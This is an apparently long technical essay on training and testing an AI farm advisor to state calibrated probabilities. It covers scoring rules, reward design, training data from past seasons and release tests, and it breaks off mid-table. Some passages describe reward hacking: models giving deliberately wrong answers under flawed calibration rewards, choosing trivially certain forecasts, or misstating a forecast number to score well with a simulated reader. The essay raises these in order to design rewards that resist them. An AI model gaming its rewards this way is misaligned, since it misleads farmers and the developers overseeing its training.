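Suppose the household sows when the forecast chance of a dry spell is 25%, and the dry spell comes. Before replying, the advisor should check the record to see whether it passed on the forecast correctly, whether the forecast was for the right place and event, and whether the recommendation fitted the costs the farmer gave. If it finds a mistake, it should say so, apologise and explain what it has corrected.

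If it finds none, it shouldn't apologise for the 25%. That would suggest that a better advisor would have known, and it might push the farmer into waiting next year when sowing is the better choice. It also shouldn't claim success by saying "I did warn you", because it recommended sowing. It can be sorry for the loss without being sorry for the odds:

"I'm sorry you lost the seedlings. On 15 June I gave a 25% chance of ten dry days in a row and recommended sowing. I have checked the forecast and the details you gave me and found no mistake. A 25% risk happens one time in four. Do you have seed to sow again? If so, I can compare the varieties that would still ripen in time."

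The last part matters most to the farmer, since the planting window may close within days.

The advisor needs to review good outcomes as well as bad ones. Baron and Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same medical decision as better when the patient recovers than when the patient dies, even if they know the odds were identical. A farmer who sowed against advice at a 60% risk and got a good crop may do the same next year. The advisor can say that it is glad the crop survived but would still advise waiting at the same risk. It can say this when the farmer next gets in touch, which avoids a separate call. If it reviewed only the failures, farmers would hear about its missed forecasts but not about those that came true.

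## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Developers do much of a language model's later training through reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring criteria determine whether the finished advisor keeps giving probabilities like "25%" or drifts into vague assurances like "it should be fine."

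A forecast tool supplies the weather probabilities, so training has to teach the model to pass them on unchanged, work out what they mean for a particular farm, and express doubt about facts it may have got wrong, such as a fungicide dose.

### Why right-or-wrong marking teaches guessing

Suppose a farmer asks for that dose, and the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, answering earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Guessing therefore earns more on average than "I don't know", however small the chance of being right. Sounding certain doesn't lower the score either, because the scoring doesn't depend on confidence.

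*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that a main reason models still invent facts is that developers compare them mostly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Some errors arise early in training, when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the paper's analysis implies that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could correct this, but a model can score higher on these tests by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it attempted almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer more often and made far fewer errors.

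Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking off points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering pays only when:

chance of being right > L / (1 + L)

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" scores zero, a model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. This scoring suits questions about fungicide doses, because the advisor can say it doesn't know and refer the farmer to the label. It doesn't suit weather forecasts, because a farmer can use a 25% chance of a dry spell even though the advisor can't say whether one will come. For forecasts, the score has to depend on the probability the model states.

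### A reward for honest numbers

A proper scoring rule does this. It gives the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score is one example. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built it into a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives:

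reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 70% confidence scores 0.91, and a wrong one scores -0.49. A wrong answer given with 20% confidence scores -0.04.

If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average. Stating 90% earns 0.27 and stating 100% earns 0.20. In general, a model that states the true chance p earns p² on average. This rises with p, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

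Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in this way:

1. The model reads a question and writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence.
2. A program compares the answer with the correct one and calculates the reward.
3. The model repeats this several times for the same question. Training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
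4. The process continues through 20,000 questions.

The questions came from HotpotQA, a test in which the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack the information it needed to be sure.

The table compares the result with the untrained model and with one rewarded only for right answers. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

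| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse on unfamiliar tests. The calibration reward halved the calibration error on those tests but left a gap of 21 points, large enough that a model could state a 4% chance of being wrong when the true chance is 25%. Good calibration on trivia carries over only in part, so a farm advisor would need training on farm questions.

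Training with the calibration reward reduces calibration error more than asking a model to analyse its uncertainty. With the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, the model trained only on right answers still had a calibration error of 34 points on HotpotQA, down from 37. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 9 points even without the analysis. Omitting the analysis also made its replies less than half as long, which helps on voice calls.

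Later work found a larger loss of accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics. Compared with rewarding only right answers, the calibration reward lowered accuracy on mathematics by less than 1 point in one model, 2 in another and 7 in the third. Their own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In the model that had lost 7 points, this method recovered more than half the loss. It also reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar tests from 28 to 19 points.

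### Rewards that a model can game

The extra point for a right answer is needed because the Brier penalty alone could favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, has an average penalty of 0.24, while an absurd answer given with 0% confidence has none.

Damani and colleagues prove that adding the point removes this incentive for the Brier score. This does not hold for every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors much more heavily, a model that is less than about 65% likely to be right would still earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

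*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which rewards a model can't exploit in this way. Doubling the Brier penalty while leaving the point for a right answer unchanged creates a loophole. The average reward for an honest answer is then p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p, the chance of being right, is below 50%. The paper found that models exploit such loopholes on ordinary datasets. A developer who increases the calibration penalty to get a more careful advisor may therefore get one that gives up on hard questions.

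*UCPO* (2026) traces both overconfidence and this kind of gaming to how current methods reward uncertainty. To fix both, it adjusts the weight of the uncertainty reward during training as the model improves and according to how hard each question is.

A weather forecast doesn't have the same loophole, because the model can't change whether it rains. The plain Brier score is safe as long as the developer fixes the event, place and dates in advance. If the model can choose what to forecast, it can earn a nearly perfect score by telling every farmer there is a 99% chance of some rain in July.

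Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that make a model tend towards overconfidence or underconfidence. For a pesticide dose, a developer may reasonably prefer underconfidence, since the farmer can check the label. For the chance of a dry spell, neither bias is safe, because errors in both directions cost farmers money.

### Several outcomes at once

Many farm questions have more than two possible answers. The rains may start in any of the next four weeks or later, and spots on a leaf may have any of several causes. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the calibration reward to lists of answers. The model lists several possibilities, gives each a probability, and receives a reward for each right answer, minus the average Brier penalty. If only one answer can be right, the probabilities must add up to no more than 100%.

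On a medical test, the model had to list three illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms. In the sample reply, it gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. Models trained this way listed an average of 0.77 correct illnesses per patient, compared with 0.65 when a model trained to give single answers replied three times. They also wrote less than half as much text. But their top choice was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. An advisor that diagnoses crop disease would face the same trade-off. A longer list helps a farmer who can look for another symptom, but a farmer who can afford only one product needs the best first guess.

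For the start of the rains, the reward should also depend on how far off a forecast is. Suppose the rains start in week 2. One forecast gave a 70% chance to week 1 and 30% to week 2, while another gave 70% to week 4 and 30% to week 2. Adding up the squared errors for each week gives both forecasts the same penalty, 0.98. Meteorologists often use the ranked probability score instead, which compares the chance that the rains have started *by* each week with what happened. Its penalties are 0.49 for the first forecast and 0.98 for the second, which would have led a farmer to wait much too long.

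### Alternatives to a stated number

A model that writes its confidence as text tends to use only a few numbers. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found this both before and after calibration training, and found that right and wrong answers often had the same stated confidence. An advisor that says "20%" or "40%" and rarely anything in between would be little use to a farmer whose decision threshold is 30%.

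Their method reserves two symbols in the model's vocabulary and calculates confidence from the probability the model assigns to one relative to the other. This confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly instead of relying on the model to generate a better number by chance. The method had the best accuracy and calibration of those they compared on mathematics and programming. An AI advisor's software could read this hidden value and insert it into the reply.

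Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) report in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that stated confidence also has the weakness of changing when the model words the same answer differently. They measure confidence by asking the model the same question several times and checking how far the answers agree in meaning. Training rewards right answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing. Calibration error averaged 11 to 13 points over four tests, compared with 16 to 20 for models trained with Damani and colleagues' method to state their confidence.

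Agreement among repeated answers can show whether a model has learned the recommended spacing for groundnut, but it can't give the chance of rain, even if every answer is "rain on Tuesday". Answering every question several times also costs more, which matters for a free service. A developer could repeat only the questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous, such as those about chemical doses.

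### From the Brier score to farmers' costs

The choice of the Brier score for training a farm advisor follows from the cost-loss rule. Protecting the crop costs a share t of the possible loss, and t is also the farmer's action threshold. A farmer who hears that the probability of bad weather is q protects the crop and pays t if q is above t. Otherwise the farmer loses y, which is 1 if bad weather comes and 0 if it doesn't.

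The advisor serves many farmers with different thresholds. Suppose these are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Farmers with thresholds below q protect and pay t, while those with thresholds above q don't protect and pay y. Their average cost is:

∫₀^q t dt + ∫_q^1 y dt = q²/2 + y(1 − q)

Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, so this can also be written as:

(q − y)²/2 + y/2

The first part is half the Brier penalty. The second depends only on the weather, so the advisor can't affect it. Training a model to minimise the Brier score therefore minimises the average cost to these farmers.

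The same calculation shows which farmers lose money when the stated probability is wrong. Suppose the true chance of a dry spell is 20%, the advisor says 30%, and each farmer stands to lose $200. Farmers with thresholds below 20% or above 30% make the same choice they would have made with the correct probability. Those in between buy protection that isn't worth its price, which leaves them $10 worse off on average. They are a tenth of all farmers, so the average loss across all farmers is $1.

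Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, applied similar reasoning to users who differ in how sure they need to be before they accept an answer. They first tried to train a model to adapt to each user by stating the user's threshold in the prompt and matching the penalty for a wrong answer to it. The model refused at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and too often even when a wrong answer carried no penalty. They then trained the model to state its confidence, averaged the reward over all thresholds, and used a simple rule to compare the stated confidence with the user's threshold afterwards. A small model trained this way on mathematics was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

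An advisor can divide the work in the same way. The language model finds out what protection and damage would cost the farmer, and ordinary code calculates the threshold and compares it with the probability.

### Giving more weight to thresholds from 15% to 35%

Farmers' thresholds are unlikely to be spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Most of the thresholds in the sowing, spraying and harvest examples above lie between 15% and 35%. If all farmers were in that range, spread evenly across it, the average cost would be:

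2.5 × (q − y)² + a term that doesn't depend on q

This formula treats any q below 0.15 as 0.15 and any q above 0.35 as 0.35. Within that range, the penalty for a given error is five times as large as before, because five times as many farmers have thresholds there. Training would therefore put much more weight on distinguishing 20% from 30%.

Errors outside the range cost nothing. The table shows the average cost per farmer of several wrong statements, again with $200 at stake. The last column spreads half the weight over all thresholds and half over the range from 15% to 35%.

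| True chance | Stated chance | Even weight from 0 to 100% | Weight only from 15% to 35% | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | $1.00 | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| 5% | 14% | $0.80 | $0 | $0.40 |
| 70% | 80% | $1.00 | $0 | $0.50 |
| 40% | 95% | $30 | $0 | $15 |

If scoring put all the weight on thresholds between 15% and 35%, a model could say "95%" whenever the true chance was above 35% without penalty. This would harm farmers whose thresholds are outside that range. In the earlier examples, the household with $150 had a threshold of 11%, and insurance raised two other households' thresholds to 42% and 50%. Farmers who saw many "95%" forecasts fail would also have good reason to stop listening to the model.

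Wu and colleagues prove that their averaged reward is strictly proper if every threshold has some weight, and Tan and colleagues reach a similar result. The half-and-half version meets this condition, but it still penalizes an error between 20% and 30% six times as heavily as an equal error between 70% and 80%.

The range from 15% to 35% is a guess based on illustrative costs. Before using it, a developer should ask a sample of farmers the questions about costs and savings and calculate their thresholds. Wu and colleagues also tested a weighting that favours thresholds near 0 and 1. For sowing decisions, that weighting would make the model most precise where few farmers need precision.

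### Training data from past seasons

Each training example could start from a real place and past date, such as a block on 15 June. The model would see the forecast for the next 30 days, the base rate, and a farmer's question with details of the crop, soil and savings. It would not see whether the dry spell came. A program would then score the model's reply against that outcome. Turtel and colleagues used outcomes in a similar way in 2025 to train a model on prediction-market questions about world events.

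Scoring against a single outcome is noisy. A model that correctly passes on a 25% chance gets a poor score one time in four, and training may push it away from the right number. If the forecast tool is well calibrated, the developer can reduce this noise by scoring the reply against the tool's probability p. Averaged over outcomes, the Brier penalty is:

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last part doesn't depend on the reply, so scoring with (q − p)² alone leads to the same best answer without the score varying by chance. This works for the chance of a dry spell. The chance of losing the crop also depends on soil and irrigation, so the developer needs records of what happened in farmers' fields, which are much scarcer than rainfall records.

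The model must not be able to find out how each season ended. Four precautions would help:

- *Use only what existed on the day.* For 15 June 2019, the model should see the forecast as it stood then, a base rate calculated from earlier years, and no documents written later.
- *Use forecasts for years the weather model hasn't seen.* An AI weather model may do better on its own training years than it will on new ones. A language model that practises with those forecasts could learn to trust them too much.
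- *Hide the year.* News reports in the language model's training text may describe India's record-dry August of 2023. If the model can recognise that season, it can score well by remembering it.
- *Keep whole seasons for testing.* Neighbouring districts often share a dry spell, so putting one in the training data and the other in the test data gives away the answer.

The last precaution also shows how little independent data there is. Twenty-five seasons in hundreds of blocks give many thousands of examples but only 25 monsoons. The developer should use these examples only to teach the model how to handle forecasts, which is the same every year.

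Before reinforcement learning starts, the model needs example dialogues to imitate. Agronomists and forecasters could write a few hundred. The dialogues should cover a farmer who misunderstands a 25% chance, a farmer who demands a yes or no, and a week for which no forecast beats the base rate. They should also include easy questions with plain, confident answers, or the model will learn to hedge everything.

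Training a model on worked examples of uncertainty analysis can make it less accurate. When Damani and colleagues gave their model 500 such examples before training it on mathematics, its calibration improved, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tests was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. They suspect that the model lost some of its earlier knowledge. A developer should therefore check that an advisor's answers about agronomy are still accurate after this kind of training.

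### Rewarding what the farmer understands

A model can state the right number in a sentence that farmers misread. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by scoring the reader's conclusion. It defines a text as linguistically calibrated if readers can use it to make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

Researchers first had Llama 2 7B, an early open model, write many paragraphs on the same topic, which another model summarised with statements of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band as the winner of a music prize, the summary would express about 90% confidence in that answer. The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B to write such summaries directly.

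In the reinforcement learning step, another model acted as the reader. It read each paragraph, listed the possible answers to a related question and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the right answer. Used this way, the logarithmic score does not reward deliberate mistakes, because misleading the reader always lowers it.

Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from the resulting texts than from those of a model trained only to be factually accurate, and their answers were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to questions on science and medicine. It also carried over to short biographies, which the model had never practised. But the researchers told the readers to ignore anything they already knew, and farmers won't ignore what they can see of the weather.

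For a farm advisor, the simulated reader should interpret messages as farmers do. It would be trained on the answers of real farmers who were shown many messages in their own languages and asked, "Out of 100 seasons like this, how many would have ten dry days in a row?" A reader that only extracts the "25%" from the text would not reproduce the misunderstanding of a farmer who thinks it will be dry for a quarter of the month.

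The reward should also score each reader's interpretation separately. Suppose a dry spell has a 25% chance and the message calls it "possible". If half the readers take this as 10% and half as 60%, their average squared error is 0.0725. Their average interpretation is 35%, which has a squared error of only 0.01, so scoring the average would leave out most of the error.

This kind of reward could teach the model to misstate the forecast. If farmers tend to read "25%" as 35%, the model could score higher by writing "15%" when the forecast is 25%. The training program should therefore reject any reply whose number differs from the forecast tool's, so that the model can improve farmers' understanding only by explaining the number better.

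In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first train a model to attach a confidence score to every sentence. Another model then rewrites the text, turning the scores into phrases that suit the audience. Human judges preferred the results to those of the strongest competing method 96% of the time on average. A developer could use this design to add a language or a voice service without repeating the costly training.

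Their main training target is less suitable for farmers because it rewards confidence that matches how consistently the model makes a claim when asked repeatedly. A model that gives the same wrong dose every time would earn the full reward from this target for expressing certainty, although training also includes smaller rewards for accuracy and for calibration against the right answers.

### Penalties for blanket hedging and for giving in

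An advisor that gives the base rate every year is calibrated but of little use, as the 18°N example showed. Band and colleagues warn of a similar problem in models whose confidence never varies.

The Brier score, unlike calibration error, penalises an advisor for always giving the average risk. If a dry spell follows a quarter of all first rains, an advisor that always gives a 25% chance has an average penalty of 0.1875. An equally well-calibrated advisor that gives 10% in half of all years and 40% in the other half has an average penalty of 0.165. So the developer should train on the Brier score and use calibration error only as a check.

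Hedging in words is harder to detect because, as Liu and colleagues note, the usual measures of whether a model's words match its confidence don't penalise repeating the same hedge. A reward based on how confident the reader ends up can help. Suppose a dose copied from the label has a 95% chance of being right, but a general disclaimer lowers the farmer's confidence to 70%. With a squared-error penalty, the disclaimer adds 0.25², or about 0.06, to the average penalty. The model would learn to drop the disclaimer for doses copied from the label and keep it for doses it hasn't been able to check.

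Farmers may also push for a different answer. One who has already paid for a tractor might say, "My brother is sowing today. Surely it's less than 25%?" To train the model not to give in, the developer can write such objections into the dialogues and score the model's final probability. If the farmer has offered no new evidence, the penalty is the square of the change in probability, so moving from 25% to 10% would add a penalty of 0.0225.

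The dialogues must also include farmers who are right to object. A farmer may say that the rain missed the village, or that the field has a well. The model should then request a new forecast or revise its estimate of the crop risk, and the program should score the revised number in the usual way. If every objection in training were baseless, the model would learn to ignore corrections. Some details, such as whether the farmer has insurance, can change the recommendation without changing the probability.

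### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Most developers of AI farm advisors start from a large company's model, which has already learned habits of expressing uncertainty. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes calibration in its standards of honesty, which means Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has and acknowledge when it doesn't know something. The constitution treats deliberately vague answers, given to placate someone or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty, and unnecessary caveats as a fault.

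Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should express doubt when it could affect the user's decision, especially when the stakes are high. The Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom did their research at OpenAI, call this ranking vague. It leaves out how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so a model can't use it to determine how sure to be before answering.

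The two documents agree on much of what a farmer needs, including that a model shouldn't change its answer just to please the user. They differ most on numbers. Under the Model Spec, a model should generally describe its own confidence in everyday language rather than percentages, unless the user asks for a figure or it is directly relevant. Anthropic's document contains no such guideline. Neither company wrote its guidance with rain forecasts in mind, so a developer should instruct either company's model to give the forecast probability every time.

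Both documents describe intended behaviour and set no limit on calibration error. A developer can't conclude from them that a particular model is well calibrated about sowing dates in Bihar.

### What fine-tuning has achieved for farm advice

Digital Green, which develops Farmer.Chat, has fine-tuned models for farmers in Bihar by training existing models further on examples of good answers. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* describes how four agricultural experts corrected nearly 12,000 answers to farmers' questions. The developers split these into about 110,000 short facts, such as "apply 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice". They trained one model to produce the facts relevant to a question and used another to turn those facts into a friendly reply.

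Fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini, a small and now outdated model, raised the share of the experts' facts that appeared in its answers from 26% to 50%. In a blind comparison on 308 questions, experts preferred the fine-tuned model's answer 66% of the time. On 200 pesticide questions, the rate of contradictions with expert advice fell from 3.2% to 1.4%, a difference of only about three cases.

The answers also contained more facts that didn't match the experts' list, and the share that matched fell from 64% to 53%. Some of the unmatched facts may be true but missing from the list. Digital Green accepts the lower share because it considers a missing safety warning more dangerous than a slightly inaccurate recommendation. But it also trained the model to prefer precise values to "hedged ranges", so a doubtful fact can look as exact as a sound one.

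Harvest timing was among the weakest subjects. It scored 45% on a measure that combines both shares, compared with 61% for irrigation, and harvest timing for vegetables scored only 23%. The developers explain that the best time to harvest depends on the variety, the weather and the market, which fixed facts can't capture. An advisor most needs a forecast and a probability for questions like these.

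Digital Green's tests cover accuracy, relevance, safety and style but not calibration, which its data could help to add. Two experts independently scored a fifth of the answers. They agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on matters of practice, such as timing under local conditions. A developer could train the model to express less confidence where experts disagree.

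The table shows how far each part of the recipe has been tested.

| Part of the recipe | Closest test so far | Test on farm decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration reward | Factual questions and mathematics (Damani and colleagues), medical diagnosis (Puri and colleagues) | None |
| Weighting by users' thresholds | Mathematics and factual questions (Wu and colleagues, Tan and colleagues) | None, and farmers' thresholds are unmeasured |
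| Past forecasts paired with outcomes | Prediction-market questions | None |
| Reward for what readers conclude | Trivia, science and biographies in English (Band and colleagues) | None |
| Penalties for blanket hedging and giving in | No close match | None |
| Fine-tuning on expert advice | Farmers' questions in Bihar | Accuracy of facts, but not farmers' choices |

The parts could also interfere with each other. Fine-tuning for precise values may undo some of the effect of training with a calibration reward, and a second model that makes replies friendlier may replace "25%" with "a small chance". A developer who combines them should do the calibration training last and score the final message in the language the farmer will receive.

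## Testing the model before release

A developer has to test the finished advisor with its forecast tool, translation and voice service connected, because any of these parts can undo what training achieved. The table lists eight tests in order, with accuracy before consistency, because it is of little use to know that an advisor gives the same probability each time if that probability is wrong.

| Test | The advisor passes if |
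|---|---|
| Calibration by lead time and region | Events given a 30% chance happen 20–40% of the time over at least 25 seasons, with the same margin for other chances |
| Skill | Its average Brier score beats the updated base rate's, and it wins in at least 18 of 25 seasons |
| Words and numbers | Readers who see only the words guess within 15 points of the number in nine replies out of ten |
| Rewording | Its advice changes no more often between wordings than between repeats of one wording |
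| Stakes | Its advice changes at the farmer's threshold and its probability stays the same |
| Missing facts | It asks for a deciding fact at least 90% of the time and asks needlessly at most 10% of the time |
| Pressure | Its probability never moves without new evidence in 300 dialogues |
| Languages | Every language passes the tests above, and none scores more than 3 points below the best |

The limits are suggestions, and a developer should tighten them where farmers have more to lose. The developer should also hold back some test cases until the final run, because cases used to fix a fault can't show whether the fix works on new questions.

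### Calibration with few seasons

Suppose an advisor has given 200 forecasts of a 30% chance of a dry spell, and the dry spell came 52 times, or 26%. The standard error, which is the typical gap that chance alone would produce, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 3 percentage points

The actual gap is 4 points, so the advisor looks well calibrated.

But this assumes that the forecasts are independent. If they cover 50 blocks in each of four seasons, one break in the monsoon can bring a dry spell to most of the blocks at once. With a correlation of 0.3 between blocks in the same season (0 would mean they had nothing in common, and 1 that they always shared the same outcome), the number of independent forecasts they are worth is:

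200 / (1 + (50 − 1) × 0.3) = 200 / 15.7 ≈ 13

With a sample of 13 instead of 200, the standard error rises to about 13 percentage points. If the dry spell actually followed 15% or 40% of the advisor's forecasts of 30%, this test would probably not detect the error.

Adding more blocks hardly helps. With this correlation, four seasons can never be worth more than 4 / 0.3, or about 13 independent cases. More seasons do help:

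| Seasons | Independent cases, at most | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 13 points |
| 10 | 33 | 8 points |
| 25 | 83 | 5 points |
| 60 | 200 | 3 points |

A pass criterion therefore needs a minimum number of seasons as well as a maximum error. Otherwise, the advisor with the least evidence would pass most easily. The 10-point margin in the list of tests is two standard errors for 25 seasons. This is wide, but with a much narrower margin, a well-calibrated advisor would often fail by chance.

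Each combination of region and lead time needs its own result, because pooling regions can hide errors. If an advisor forecasts a 30% chance of a dry spell, and dry spells follow 15% of those forecasts in one region and 45% in another, the combined figure can still come out at exactly 30%. With five regions and four lead times, a well-calibrated advisor would miss the limit in about one of the 20 results by chance. A single miss is therefore a reason to look more closely, while misses at every lead time in one region suggest a real fault.

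Forecasts for the next two days are easier to test because a season contains many separate spells of rain. If the correlation were only 0.02, the 200 forecasts would provide as much information as about 100 independent ones, with a standard error of less than 5 points.

Testers can check separately, and without waiting years, whether the advisor passes on the forecast tool's number unchanged. An advisor that altered 1% of numbers would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 varied replies without a mistake. The same check should cover the place, dates and units. *AgriWorld* (2026) uses small programs to find such errors in answers to questions about farm data.

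### What past forecasts can add

Few developers can wait 25 seasons, so most of the evidence on calibration has to come from archives. Forecasters can run today's weather model from the conditions on past dates, as Aitken and colleagues did for 2000 to 2024. This shows how the model would have performed in El Niño years and in early and late monsoons. The results may make an AI weather model look better than it is if it trained on the same years. Forecasts archived at the time avoid this problem, but they came from older models and may make the current one look worse than it is.

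Archives cover only the seasons that happened, and the oldest seasons may be a poor guide to a warmer climate. They also contain no conversations with farmers, so they can show that a forecast was good, but not that the advisor would have looked up the right block or understood the question.

A developer can also run the advisor for one season without farmers and record what it would have told them. One season amounts to only about three independent cases, which is too few to judge calibration well, but the run can reveal practical faults, such as a server that keeps returning last week's forecast.

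Crop simulators can generate any number of artificial seasons for testing. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide when to irrigate and fertilise simulated crops in normal weather, then tested it in drought and in wet, hot and cold seasons. The version that reasoned before acting earned more than a conventional neural network in all of these conditions. A version without reasoning did almost nothing.

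In another simulation, the model chose a crop and planting week each year for 19 years, with prices outside the range it had trained on. On a scale where taking no action scores 0 and a fixed rule for rotating maize and soybeans scores 1, the trained model scored 1.07. Before training, its best score was 0.54.

Simulated seasons are useful for testing how an advisor acts in rare conditions such as drought, but they can't show whether its weather probabilities are calibrated, because the developer decides how often those conditions occur in the simulation.

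### Skill and the crop-choice test

The skill test compares the advisor's Brier score with that of the updated base rate in each season. Both are scored on the same seasons, so an unusually hard one affects both scores. An advisor with no advantage would get the better score in about half the seasons. By luck, it would do so in four out of four seasons 6% of the time, but in at least 18 out of 25 only 2% of the time.

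A test with many questions can still provide little evidence. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes a crop-choice task built from an American fruit-market report published in September 2021, with added prices and yields for California. The model has to choose the fruit that will have the highest price multiplied by yield in the following year. The task has 120 problems, one for every set of two or more fruits out of seven, so all the answers depend on the same seven fruits' results in a single year.

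One method has the model list the unknowns that matter, judge how likely each possible value is, and rank crops under many combinations of those values. Ordinary code then picks the crop with the highest expected value. With this method, GPT-4 made the best choice in 73.3% of problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did so in 33.3% when asked directly, compared with about 30% for random guessing.

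All 120 problems come from one season. The fruit that did best in 2022 is the right answer in all 63 problems that include it, and the runner-up is the right answer in another 31. A model that picked the best fruit whenever it was an option, picked the runner-up when it wasn't, and guessed on the rest would get at least 94 problems right, or 78%.

The task also hardly tests whether a model uses probabilities well. In a version with fewer samples, replacing GPT-4's likelihoods with equal ones reduced accuracy only from 60.0% to 58.3%.

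Later results varied widely. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on the same task. The DeLLMa method raised GPT-4's accuracy from 27.5% to 70.0% but lowered the newer GPT-4o's from 50.8% to 27.5%. The paper's own method, which has the model score the features of each option before choosing, reached 76.7% with GPT-4o. These models are well behind today's, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current advisor would perform.

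A better crop-choice test would compare the average income from the advisor's choices, across many seasons and places, with the income from a simple rule such as planting last year's crop. Counting only how often the advisor picked the crop that earned the most would penalise it for sound choices that turned out badly.

### Agreement between words and numbers

An advisor might write "a 25% chance of a dry spell" and then add "so it's very unlikely", a phrase many farmers would take to mean much less than 25%. To test for this, a developer can delete the number from each reply and ask readers what chance the remaining words suggest.

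Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, built a program that estimates how confident a reply sounds to readers. They had four language models write 40,000 replies at different levels of confidence and collected five human ratings, from 0 to 100, for each of 10,000 replies. A small model trained on human ratings came within about 7 points of the average rating, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. The small model needs little enough computing power to run on every test reply.

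Those 7 points understate how much readers disagree, because the researchers discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average of selected raters who had followed the instructions. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings remained, and only 1,622 replies still had the three ratings needed for the final test. The replies were also in English and expressed confidence in trivia answers. A developer should collect ratings from farmers, in their own languages, and keep the ratings that disagree, because a phrase that farmers interpret very differently is unsuitable even if their average is right. The 15-point limit is about twice the program's typical error because a stricter limit would often penalise the advisor for the program's mistakes.

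Tao and colleagues also found that a model can be better calibrated in numbers than in words, or the reverse. On one trivia test, GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 29 points when it gave percentages and 48 when it answered in its ordinary wording. On another, the error was 32 points for percentages and 25 for ordinary wording. A model that does well on one therefore still needs to be tested on the other.

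### Rewording the same probability

The model should give two neighbouring farmers with the same costs the same advice on whether to sow, even if one says there's a 75% chance the rains will last and the other says there's a 25% chance they'll stop.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested this with a set of questions called FrameBench-HPS. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, such as whether to put $8,000 of savings into a friend's business. They gave each scenario four chances of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and worded each chance in three ways: as a gain, as the chance that the good outcome would not happen, and neutrally. Seven models answered the resulting 2,880 questions with yes, no or uncertain.

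Switching between the gain and loss wordings changed the advice in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 33.4% for GPT-5. Nearly all the changes (98.1%) were into or out of "uncertain". Only 0.6% of cases went directly from yes to no or the reverse, so a developer who counted only direct reversals would have missed nearly all the changes.

Most of the answers that changed became more cautious under the loss wording. In 1,301 cases, "uncertain" became "no", and in 681, "yes" became "uncertain". If the same happens with farm questions, farmers who ask about the dry spell will wait more often than those who ask about the rains.

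The researchers then tested three of the models on 32 scenarios reserved for this purpose, asking each question three times.

| Version of the question | Advice changed between gain and loss wording |
|---|---|
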